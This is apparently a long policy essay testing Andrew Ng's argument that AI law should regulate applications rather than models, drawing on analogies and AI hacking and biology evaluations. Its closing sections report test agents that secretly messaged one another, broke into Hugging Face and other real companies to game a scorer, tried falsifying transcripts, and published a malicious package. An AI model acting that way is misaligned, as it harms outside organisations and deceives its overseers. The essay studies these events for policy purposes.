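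LeCun has compared AI to jets for years. According to Gizmodo, he said in 2023 that regulating AI at that point would be like regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. TechSpot quotes him as saying that nobody in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe. The engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in 1930 and first ran one in 1937, so LeCun is right that there was nothing to certify in 1930. But authorities now certify the engine as well as the aircraft, so his example doesn't favor regulating only the application. It supports waiting until there is a model to test, which is when most of the duties in frontier AI bills apply.

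Engine rules mainly address malfunctions, however, and nobody expects an engine maker to prevent hijackings. The U.S. Code's *General requirements* now lists cybersecurity among the standards the FAA sets for engines, but this protects the engine from attackers and doesn't cover harm its owner might do to the public. Aviation law is therefore a good precedent for testing models for faults and a weaker one for duties to prevent misuse.

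Export controls on gas centrifuge parts are a closer precedent for misuse, and they cover some motor parts. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it in a tube whose wall moves at 300 meters per second or more. The Federal Register (2014) printed a list of centrifuge parts that companies may not export without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The list includes stators (the stationary parts of electric motors) that run at 600 hertz or more with a power of at least 40 volt-amps. A simple two-pole motor turns once per cycle, so at 600 hertz it makes 36,000 turns a minute, ten times its speed on ordinary American current. At 40 volt-amps, it would have less than 3 percent of the power of a 2-horsepower blender motor.

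Ng could reply that the list covers only stators "especially designed or prepared" for centrifuges, so the law still regulates them by purpose. But another export rule covers a more general component, the frequency changer, which controls how fast a motor turns. That rule, copied in Base's *ECCN 3A225*, applies to frequency changers that are "usable as" a motor drive and reach the same 600 hertz and 40 volt-amps. Factories use such drives in high-speed machine tools. The rule depends on what the device can do, whatever its maker intended.

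The law treats some chemicals and germs in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids turning any toxic chemical into a weapon, which is a rule about use. But it also requires governments to declare plants that produce more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas that also goes into inks and dyes. In the United States, a laboratory must register before holding dangerous strains of anthrax, even if it plans to use them only to develop a vaccine.

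Ordinary motors aren't subject to controls of this kind because the controls would achieve almost nothing. A bomb maker who can't buy one motor can buy another or take one from a washing machine, and the motor contributes little to the damage anyway. An enrichment program, however, can't easily replace its high-speed drives. A severe harm depends on the controlled items, substitutes for them are hard to get, and controlling them burdens relatively few legitimate buyers.

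Ng's general principle therefore needs the qualification that the law leaves a component alone when controls would do more harm than they prevent. A model that gives an attacker no more help than a search engine is like the blender motor, while one that finds security flaws no freely available tool can find is more like the frequency changer. The law's treatment of components doesn't show which kind a developer has trained, so there is reason to have someone test the model.

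### Which differences matter

A model is very different from a motor, as critics of the comparison often point out, but some of the differences affect only Ng's choice of example. In Time, he also compared AI developers to computer makers, who cannot guarantee that no criminal will use their machines to hack into a bank. A computer is far more versatile than a motor and runs on instructions made of numbers, yet the law doesn't make its manufacturer guard against such misuse. So a model's versatility, or the fact that it is "a piece of math", does little to weaken his conclusion.

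Other differences weaken the comparison. An engineer can read a motor's speed, torque and temperature limits off a data sheet, and those limits stay the same after the sale. Nobody can write a complete data sheet for a model, because users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. This gives lawmakers a reason to require tests that would be pointless for a motor, but also a reason not to punish a developer merely for failing to find every ability.

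A capable model can supply some of the knowledge that an attacker lacks, whereas a motor or a computer doesn't supply a criminal with skill. A bomb maker must know how to build the bomb, and a hacker must write or find the program that the computer runs. If a model supplies such knowledge, its developer has contributed more to the crime than a motor maker could, although the attacker still chose to commit it.

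Models can also select actions that nobody specified. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to raise its score on a programming test, and the agent breaks into another company's server to find the answers. The user never intended a crime, so the agent's builders may be the only people left to hold responsible. A law on applications can still apply to a company that turned the model into a product. This difference from motors weakens Ng's conclusion mainly when the developer is running the model and there is no product.

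The difference that most weakens the comparison is that developers can train a model to refuse some requests. No engineer can build a motor that works in a dialysis machine but not in a bomb. Refusals are unreliable, as Ng says, but they still give developers a precaution against misuse that motor makers don't have.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas a second electric motor costs about as much as the first. According to the list in the Federal Register, an enrichment plant needs so many identical parts that the quantity can reveal what they are for. Quantity is no such clue with a model, since a single copy of the weights can serve any number of people. These differences strengthen the case for checking a model before its developer publishes the weights, but they also mean that rules on who may hold a copy afterwards will probably fail.

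At least one difference between motors and AI models helps Ng, because American courts may treat some software as speech, while nobody has a constitutional right to sell motors. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program, and a federal court agreed that the program's code was speech. Mark and Scher (2025) note in *Governing AI R&D* that the ruling does not bind other courts. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If they are right, the First Amendment would limit restrictions on research more than requirements for releasing models.

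### Guarantees and reasonable care

Ng is right that it would be unfair to make a motor maker guarantee that nobody would misuse its motor, but SB 1047 required developers only to take reasonable care.

Engine makers don't guarantee safety either. Under FAA guidance, the safety analysis aims to keep the risk from engine failures "acceptably low", with tighter limits for worse outcomes. For the most hazardous failures, such as debris bursting out of the engine, the maker has to show a rate of no more than about one per 10 million flight hours. If 1,000 engines each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 3 million hours a year together, so a compliant fleet could have such a failure about every three years.

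Nobody can calculate a comparable rate for the misuse of a model, because attackers deliberately look for its weak points. Suppose a model's safeguards block 90 percent of an attacker's attempts, and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, the attacker has an 88 percent chance of having succeeded at least once (1 − 0.9^20). Now suppose the developer also monitors accounts, and each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of getting the attacker's account closed. The chance of succeeding before losing the account is then 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36 percent. Monitoring doesn't guarantee that the attack will fail, since the attacker could open another account, but it makes the attack considerably harder.

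American courts often judge reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution with the harm it could have been expected to prevent. Any precaution Ng's motor maker took against bombs would be some burden and prevent almost no harm, so reasonable care would require none, and the motor maker would be safe even under a law worded like SB 1047. The same comparison could require a model developer to have monitoring and refusals that work reasonably well.

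Anthropic's early objection to the bill was more accurate than Ng's. Anthropic complained that the Attorney General could sue for negligence even if there had been no disaster, according to Fortune (2024). In an ordinary negligence case, the court knows what went wrong and can ask which precaution would have prevented it. If no harm had occurred, the two sides would have to argue about precautions against an accident that neither could describe. The final text limited the main penalty to cases of actual harm or imminent threat, which resolved much of this objection.

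Existing law already has an answer to the question of when a component's maker should pay. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of American law that many courts follow, sets out what lawyers call the component-parts doctrine. Someone who sells a component is liable for harm from the finished product in two situations:

- the component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm;
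- the seller took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

Otherwise, the responsibility usually falls on the company that made the finished product. The reasoning is close to Ng's. A company that sells switches to a thousand manufacturers can't become an expert on everything they make.

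The motor maker clearly isn't liable for the bomb, because its motor worked properly and it had no part in the bomb's design. The model in a cyberattack is harder to judge. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. No alternative motor design would have stopped the bomb, but a developer that left out cheap and effective safeguards might have sold a defective component.

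| Standard | Motor in a bomb | Model in a major cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against misuse | Maker liable | Developer liable |
| Reasonable care, as in SB 1047 | Maker not liable, since no sensible precaution would have helped | Developer liable if it failed to test or to add safeguards that a careful company would have used |
| Component-parts doctrine | Maker not liable | Developer possibly liable if it left out reasonable safeguards or helped to design a defective product |

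The last entry is uncertain because courts haven't settled whether a model is a "product", and a hacker who uses one isn't a manufacturer assembling parts. Courts also often hold that another person's deliberate crime breaks the causal link between a seller and the harm. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim against Google go forward on the theory that it had supplied a component of a companion chatbot. The case concerned a teenager's death, not a cyberattack, and the judge had not decided whether Google was at fault. But the ruling shows that the doctrine won't automatically protect the developer of a general-purpose model.

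### What compliance costs

Even a duty that developers can meet may cost too much. Ng expects the cost of compliance to fall hardest on small and open-source developers, while supporters of SB 1047 thought it would be minor. Bengio (2024) called the bill a "bare minimum" with light compliance requirements. Marcus argued that every company under its strictest rules was worth billions and could easily "fill out some paperwork and run a few tests". He added that seven companies had already promised President Biden that they would test their models, so the bill would mostly have held them to that promise. Neither Bengio nor Marcus estimated the cost.

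If compliance costs $5 million a year, it adds half a percent to the training costs of a company that trains one $1 billion model a year, and 5 percent to those of a company that trains one $100 million model. Ng is right that fixed costs weigh more on smaller companies. Under SB 1047, they would have weighed most on a company that spent just over $10 million fine-tuning someone else's covered model with enough computation to become its developer. Compliance could have added almost half to what that company spent. Nearly all of those usually called small or open-source developers would have been below both thresholds and paid nothing directly.

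There is little public evidence of what companies spend on compliance. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic still released Fable 5 that June. In 2025 Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models, signed the EU's voluntary code, as did several small European firms. This suggests that having to write plans and reports hasn't been ruinous for developers. But few of the small signatories train models large enough for the code's heaviest duties, and SB 53 asks for much less than SB 1047 did, so these examples are poor evidence of how audits or a statutory duty of reasonable care would affect developers.

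Fortune also reports that OpenAI suggested companies would leave California to avoid SB 1047. Senator Wiener called this a "tired argument", because the bill would have applied to any company that offered its services to Californians. To avoid the bill, a developer would have had to give up its customers in the most populous state, which would probably have cost far more than the audits.

Ng could find better support in the history of medical implants. In the 1980s the company Vitek made jaw implants with small amounts of DuPont's Teflon, and after the implants failed, hundreds of patients sued DuPont. DuPont won most of the cases but spent millions of dollars defending them. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Their fear of lawsuits deprived patients of useful products, and Ng predicts that developers will similarly withhold useful models.

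Congress responded in 1998 with a law that protects suppliers whose materials meet the buyer's specifications. Lawmakers could similarly protect developers that meet a published safety standard, though this would help the public only if the standard were good. The danger from lawsuits was smaller under SB 1047 than in the implant cases because, as Marcus noted, private citizens could not sue under the bill. Victims could still have sued under ordinary tort law.

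### Drugs and nuclear material

Supporters of stricter rules also draw comparisons. Mark and Scher use aviation, drug approval and nuclear licensing to explain a system in which developers would need the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. SB 1047 required no such permission. Like Ng's comparison, these hold only if the law is right about drugs and nuclear material and models resemble them in the respects that matter.

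Drugs clearly meet the first part of the test, because patients can't tell whether a pill is safe and the harm may be permanent. Drugs are also a counterexample to the claim that a regulator needs a single known use. A company seeks approval for a drug to treat a stated disease, but American doctors may legally prescribe it for other diseases, and the government still evaluates the drug itself.

Models resemble drugs much less in what a test can prove. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, statisticians can be about 95 percent confident that the reaction affects fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar patients. If a model gives no dangerous answers to 3,000 test questions, the same calculation applies only to questions like those in the test, and an attacker will look for a different one. The drug also stays the same after approval, whereas customers can fine-tune a model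 or connect it to new tools.

Mark and Scher concede that developers don't "discover" models as chemists discover drugs, but they like that drug regulators stay involved from early research until after a medicine goes on sale. This is the most useful part of the comparison, since testing a model once is not enough. The timetable fits less well, because clinical trials often take years and a developer may replace its best model within months. The drug comparison therefore supports repeated testing and monitoring better than it supports a long approval process before each release.

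People who compare AI to nuclear technology often confuse weapons with what is needed to make them. In his Senate statement, Ng rejected any comparison between AI, "which helps us make better decisions", and nuclear weapons, "which blow up cities". This is a fair answer to anyone who likens a chatbot to a bomb, but a weaker one to Mark and Scher, who cite the licensing of nuclear reactors. A reactor produces useful electricity, but its owner still needs a construction permit and an operating license because an accident could do enormous damage.

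Controls on nuclear material work largely because the material is scarce and hard to make. An enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, and inspectors can count them. In AI, the closest equivalent is the supply of advanced chips, which are also physical and come from few factories. Mark and Scher suggest that chips may be "the fissile material of the future". Model weights are much less like uranium, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The comparison is therefore a better argument for controlling chips, or for guarding weights before release, than for most other duties on models.

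Mark and Scher also discuss whether the government could keep dangerous AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear research. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Secrecy may have delayed the German program, although much of the underlying physics was already public. For AI, Mark and Scher expect courts to presume that a ban on publishing research is unconstitutional unless the government shows a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A requirement that developers test their models would be much easier to defend in court.

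## Whether danger lies in the model or in its use

A law that makes developers test their models is useful only if the tests reveal something about the harm those models will do. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whom Ng credits with the idea that safety is a property of applications, think testing a model alone reveals fairly little. Their essay *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) is the most careful argument for the application view, and it doesn't rely on a comparison with motors.

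### What the model can't see

A phishing email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the attacker adds after a model writes the text, and nothing in the text itself is malicious. A marketing department could ask for nearly the same email, so a model that refused all such requests would refuse a lot of ordinary office work.

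Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in disinformation. Even a model that never wrote a false sentence could help a propagandist, because an accurate summary of a news story can mislead readers when someone puts it in the wrong context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones did. They think biology is similar because most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask is about general laboratory work. The only way to ensure that a model never helped a bioterrorist would be to have it refuse all help with bioengineering.

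A model has only the context that the user reveals, a difficulty that Anderljung and colleagues also concede. This problem is harder to fix than jailbreaks, which a better-trained model might resist, because someone who asks for an ordinary email has no refusal to get around.

The argument is strong for phishing, but its strength depends on how common misuse is, how much damage it does, and how much honest users benefit. Suppose one in 1,000 requests for a certain kind of email comes from a criminal who does $200 of damage with it, while each honest request is worth $1 to the person who makes it. Refusing all 1,000 prevents $200 of damage and costs honest users $999, so the model should write the emails. Now suppose one in a million requests for help making a virus more contagious comes from someone planning an attack, and answering it would add $10 billion to the expected damage. Refusing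 all one million requests is then worthwhile unless the average honest answer is worth more than $10,000, and the model can do this without identifying the attacker.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of reasoning for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse images. They also consider a blanket refusal to produce nudity worthwhile, even though some requests for it are innocent. They don't extend this reasoning to dangerous biology, because they think the refusals would have to cover the whole field. That seems too pessimistic if a developer can separate a few very dangerous topics from routine laboratory questions, although a patient attacker could still break a dangerous project into routine questions.

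In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor might not object much, since they themselves say that training models to refuse requests is not useless.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor ask of developers

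Ng's use of their work makes the two sound more opposed to duties on developers than they are. They do want most defenses placed where attackers use a model's output. Against phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites, which work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Narayanan and Kapoor would still have people test models before release, to warn defenders what attackers will soon be able to do. Their example is an AI system that could carry out a complicated cyberattack from start to finish. In their view, no test can show that a model is safe from misuse, because someone can always misuse it.

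They don't think developers should lead these tests. A developer can train its model to stop giving dangerous answers, but it may have no remedy if it discovers how attackers could turn the model into a hacking tool. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing such a tool, so it would be better off not looking. Outsiders have less reason to avoid finding these problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also want anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A host can review hundreds of requests from one account and judge the user's intentions much better than from any single request. They think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since developers profit from the beneficial ones, but they see no legal tool for enforcing this.

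A frontier AI bill could easily include outside testing of dangerous abilities and monitoring by hosts. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object more to a law that treated a good test result as proof of safety.

### Tests of hacking ability

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has since run the kind of test they asked for. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first exploring it to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

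AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10, and it took over a second network, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to take over. These results show that the models could succeed, but ten attempts each are too few to show how reliably. The rise from three to six could easily be chance, and three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

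These networks had no defenders and few protections, so AISI and an outside security firm spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy. It had encrypted or signed internal traffic and intrusion-detection software. The models started without login credentials and had to obtain a scrambled form of an administrator's password, to which nobody had planted a route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

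| Model | Simulated network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

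The results surprised AISI, which built the test and had not expected any public model to solve Zero Energy in 2026, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the password.

None of the models was a hacking product. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra for complex professional and scientific work, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so training that produces a better programmer will tend to produce a better hacker. This is good support for Anderljung and colleagues' claim that general training can create dangerous abilities, but not proof, because outsiders don't know how many hacking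 exercises the developers included in the training.

The tests have limits that favor Narayanan and Kapoor. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, told the models to attack and gave them a place to start, and no security team was there to respond. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the setup also let the models reach protected servers without first breaking into the outer ones. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI itself says that a real attacker would have to get past the developer's safeguards, gain access to a network, and avoid or outpace its defenders.

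Even so, the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He advised organizations to disconnect what doesn't need to be online, install security fixes within hours and rehearse their response to a breach. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of early warning, followed by defense outside the model. The work then falls on thousands of organizations that had no part in training the model, a burden on society that the two acknowledge.

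### What the developers say about their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic also see much of the danger as lying in the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sorts models by what they could do. A model at the "High" level for hacking might help with complex intrusions or write programs that exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker (Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*). In the 2025 version, a model can reach the next level, "Critical", by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, and Zero Energy tested something very close to this.

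OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026 after the model showed critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). The company classes both Astra models as Critical. Irregular, an outside evaluator, was more cautious. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Evaluators evidently don't agree on how well protected a system must be to count as hardened, so a legal threshold that used the word would have to define it precisely.

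Anthropic also covered biological and chemical weapons in its system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the safety testing report released with the models in June 2026. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give significant help to attackers who already had ample resources, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons of this kind. Bengio's worry about companies judging the safety of their own models applies here.

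The companies could be mistaken, or could gain from making their products sound powerful, so the fact that they measure danger this way doesn't prove Ng wrong. But it makes it harder to claim that nobody can assess a model before it becomes an application. OpenAI made a costly decision about Astra based on such an assessment.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best public evidence on biology is much more favorable to Ng. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with the models' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour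 sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The three core tasks in the process were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. AI gave no detectable advantage in completing all three. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

Ng had predicted something like this when he told the Senate that advice on winning an Olympic medal doesn't make winning one easy. Narayanan and Kapoor also said that the practical work would be the hard part, but they were less accurate about which tasks would be hard. They named keeping cells alive as an obstacle, yet 55 percent of the participants without AI managed it, as did 69 percent of those with AI. The models seemed to help most with this task. Nearly everyone failed at assembling DNA and producing the virus.

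Other results suggest that the models helped a little. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to more than doubling the likelihood of success.

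The trial was also too small to reliably detect a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting such an effect. The participants didn't always use the models well, either. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

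Participants in the trial began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and got access to GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended. These models all came out well before Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, and there seems to be no comparable public trial of the 2026 models. The trial supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

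The models look more dangerous in tests done on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On one task that involved writing code for DNA fragments, their average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78, though the models made no difference on long written questions about virology. Someone who judged the danger from these tests alone would probably overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory.

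A British government announcement in December 2025 was less reassuring. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would once have been beyond them. The announcement gives no trial numbers to compare with those of Hong and colleagues. Both findings could be correct if AI helps with single procedures but not with a long series of them, and the intermediate steps in Hong and colleagues' trial roughly suggest this.

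The safety filters were off, so safeguards can't explain the small effect. The participants lacked manual skill and couldn't always recognize the models' mistakes, including wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Much of the difficulty in biology in mid-2025 therefore lay outside the model. Hacking is different because an AI agent with network access can carry out the attack itself. A single answer about whether the danger lies in the model is thus unlikely to be right for both biology and hacking.

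### Software and safeguards around the model

The same model can also perform very differently depending on the software it runs through. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

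The software around a model affects its performance at hacking as well as at harmless puzzles. AISI says its shorter hacking tests understate what models can do because it uses simple software and limits the text per task. A developer or government office that tested a model only with simple software could therefore miss abilities that a skilled attacker would bring out.

Developers can release the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers one underlying model as Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against uses such as hacking and weapons work, and as Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them. OpenAI likewise gives vetted security professionals a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. When AISI published its Zero Energy results, OpenAI replied that the public version of the model had stricter protections than the one AISI had tested, TRT Haber reports.

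Such protections are improving but incomplete. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours with a later generation of models. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody can judge a model's safety from its weights alone. Whether Anthropic's model is likely to help a hacker depends on which version the hacker can get. But the cases don't support Ng's conclusion that the law should leave the developer alone, because in each of them the developer controls most of what surrounds the model. Anthropic decides which safeguards to attach, OpenAI decides whom to vet, and both can watch accounts for signs of an attack.

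The two sides nearly agree about chatbots, since Ng would regulate ChatGPT as an application. They disagree more about models that a developer's own staff use without the public safeguards, and about downloaded weights, which other people run in settings they choose.

### Horsepower and training computation

Frontier AI bills mostly use the amount of computation used in training to decide which models to cover. Ng objected to this before the Senate, comparing it to regulating motors by their horsepower. He granted that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either could go into a dangerous medical device, a bioweapons laboratory or an armed drone. Similarly, small and large models can both give bad medical advice, produce disinformation or control weapons.

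These examples show that small models can do harm, but a model's size may still help predict its risk. The law does use horsepower where it is a fair guide to risk. In the European Union, the holder of an intermediate motorcycle license may not ride a motorcycle of more than 35 kilowatts, or about 47 horsepower. That limit is sensible even though a reckless rider could kill someone on a weaker motorcycle.

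Ng could reply that the regulator in this case already knows the motor is in a motorcycle. Legislators don't know how a frontier model will be used, but a bill can cover only a few kinds of harm, as SB 1047 did. Training computation is then a useful trigger if it predicts whether a model could contribute to those harms. It probably does so fairly well among models of the same generation, because developers who use more computation generally get more capable models, but it becomes a less accurate predictor over the years.

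One reason is that developers learn to get more from each operation. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, the performance of a model trained with 10^26 operations could be matched two years later with 1.25 × 10^25, which is far below SB 1047's threshold but still just above the European one.

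Developers can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model gains abilities that cost far more to develop the first time. Google trained Gemma 3, an open-weight model released in 2025, partly by distillation. Its largest version has 27 billion weights and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (2.7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^13) = 2.3 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took about nine times as many, yet users rated Gemma 3's answers well above GPT-4's in blind comparisons on a public website.

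Training computation also doesn't include the computation people use when they run a model. In The Last Ones, models got further as AISI allowed them more tokens, up to 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that. A criminal could easily afford GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, which used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security.

Ng is right that a fixed number of operations is a poor measure of danger, and Narayanan and Kapoor have reason to call the choice of 10^26 rather arbitrary. But these objections, like Newsom's similar complaint about SB 1047, support choosing a better trigger rather than leaving every model unexamined.

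A short test of abilities could do much of what the threshold does. At $168 a run, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. A regulator could use computation to exclude only very small models, have outsiders run a few standard tests on the rest, and reserve the heavier duties for models that score high. Most of the expense would come from building new tests as models outgrow the old ones. A developer might also try to make its model score low, and cheap tests may not exist for biology, where Hong and colleagues needed a laboratory and eight weeks.

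### What would settle the question

An experiment on hacking could separate the effect of the model from the effect of its surroundings. Researchers could test an older and a newer model, each with simple and with advanced software, with safeguards on and off, and with and without a security team defending the network. Running each of the 16 combinations 20 times would take 320 runs. Excluding the security staff's pay, this would cost less than $140,000 even if every run cost $429, the median for GPT-6 Astra.

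If the newer model did much better even against safeguards and defenders, a good part of the danger would come from the model itself, and a test before release could detect it. If safeguards stopped the attacks but defenders didn't, there would be a strong case for placing duties on whoever runs the model. If ordinary defenders stopped both models about equally well, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the stronger argument.

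For biology, someone would have to repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more people. The researchers would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. A third group could use the same models with their safeguards on. If the unprotected models doubled the success rate and the safeguards removed most of the gain, developers would have evidence of a danger and of a way to reduce it. If a trial of that size found almost no effect, Ng's comparison with the Olympic medal would hold for novices using the models tested.

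## Harm from models that are not yet products

Under the definition Ng gave the Senate, a model that a company is still testing, with no end users, is technology and not an application. A law that covered only applications would therefore not cover it, however capable it was. But a model can cause harm before anyone offers it to users. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

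### The attack on Hugging Face

The company was Hugging Face, whose platform more than 18 million developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises from the University of California, Berkeley. In each exercise, a model must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, was also involved. Both ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, because the company wanted to measure their full abilities.

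The most detailed outside account comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests. An agent is a running copy of a model that can use tools and take many steps without a person's approval. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on an internal server. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Assuming OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, those 700 were at most about 3.5 percent of the total.

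The agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator access to a whole cluster. They also obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. To get that far, they used logins that other people had accidentally exposed online, and they attacked one other outside service.

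METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Many had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) recounts that within four hours, some had worked out how to produce the right flag without doing the exercise. But in their recorded reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag obtained the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face for clues about this scorer and experimented with falsifying their transcripts. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have handed in the flag and passed.

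METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators examined and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators had so much text to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

### Other tests that reached real organizations

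OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, a miscommunication had left the test environment open to the internet 141,006 times. In three cases, a model broke into a real company that it at first treated as part of the exercise. In one, an internal model realized the target was real and stopped. In the other two, the intrusion continued, and one model published a malicious software package that was downloaded 15 times.

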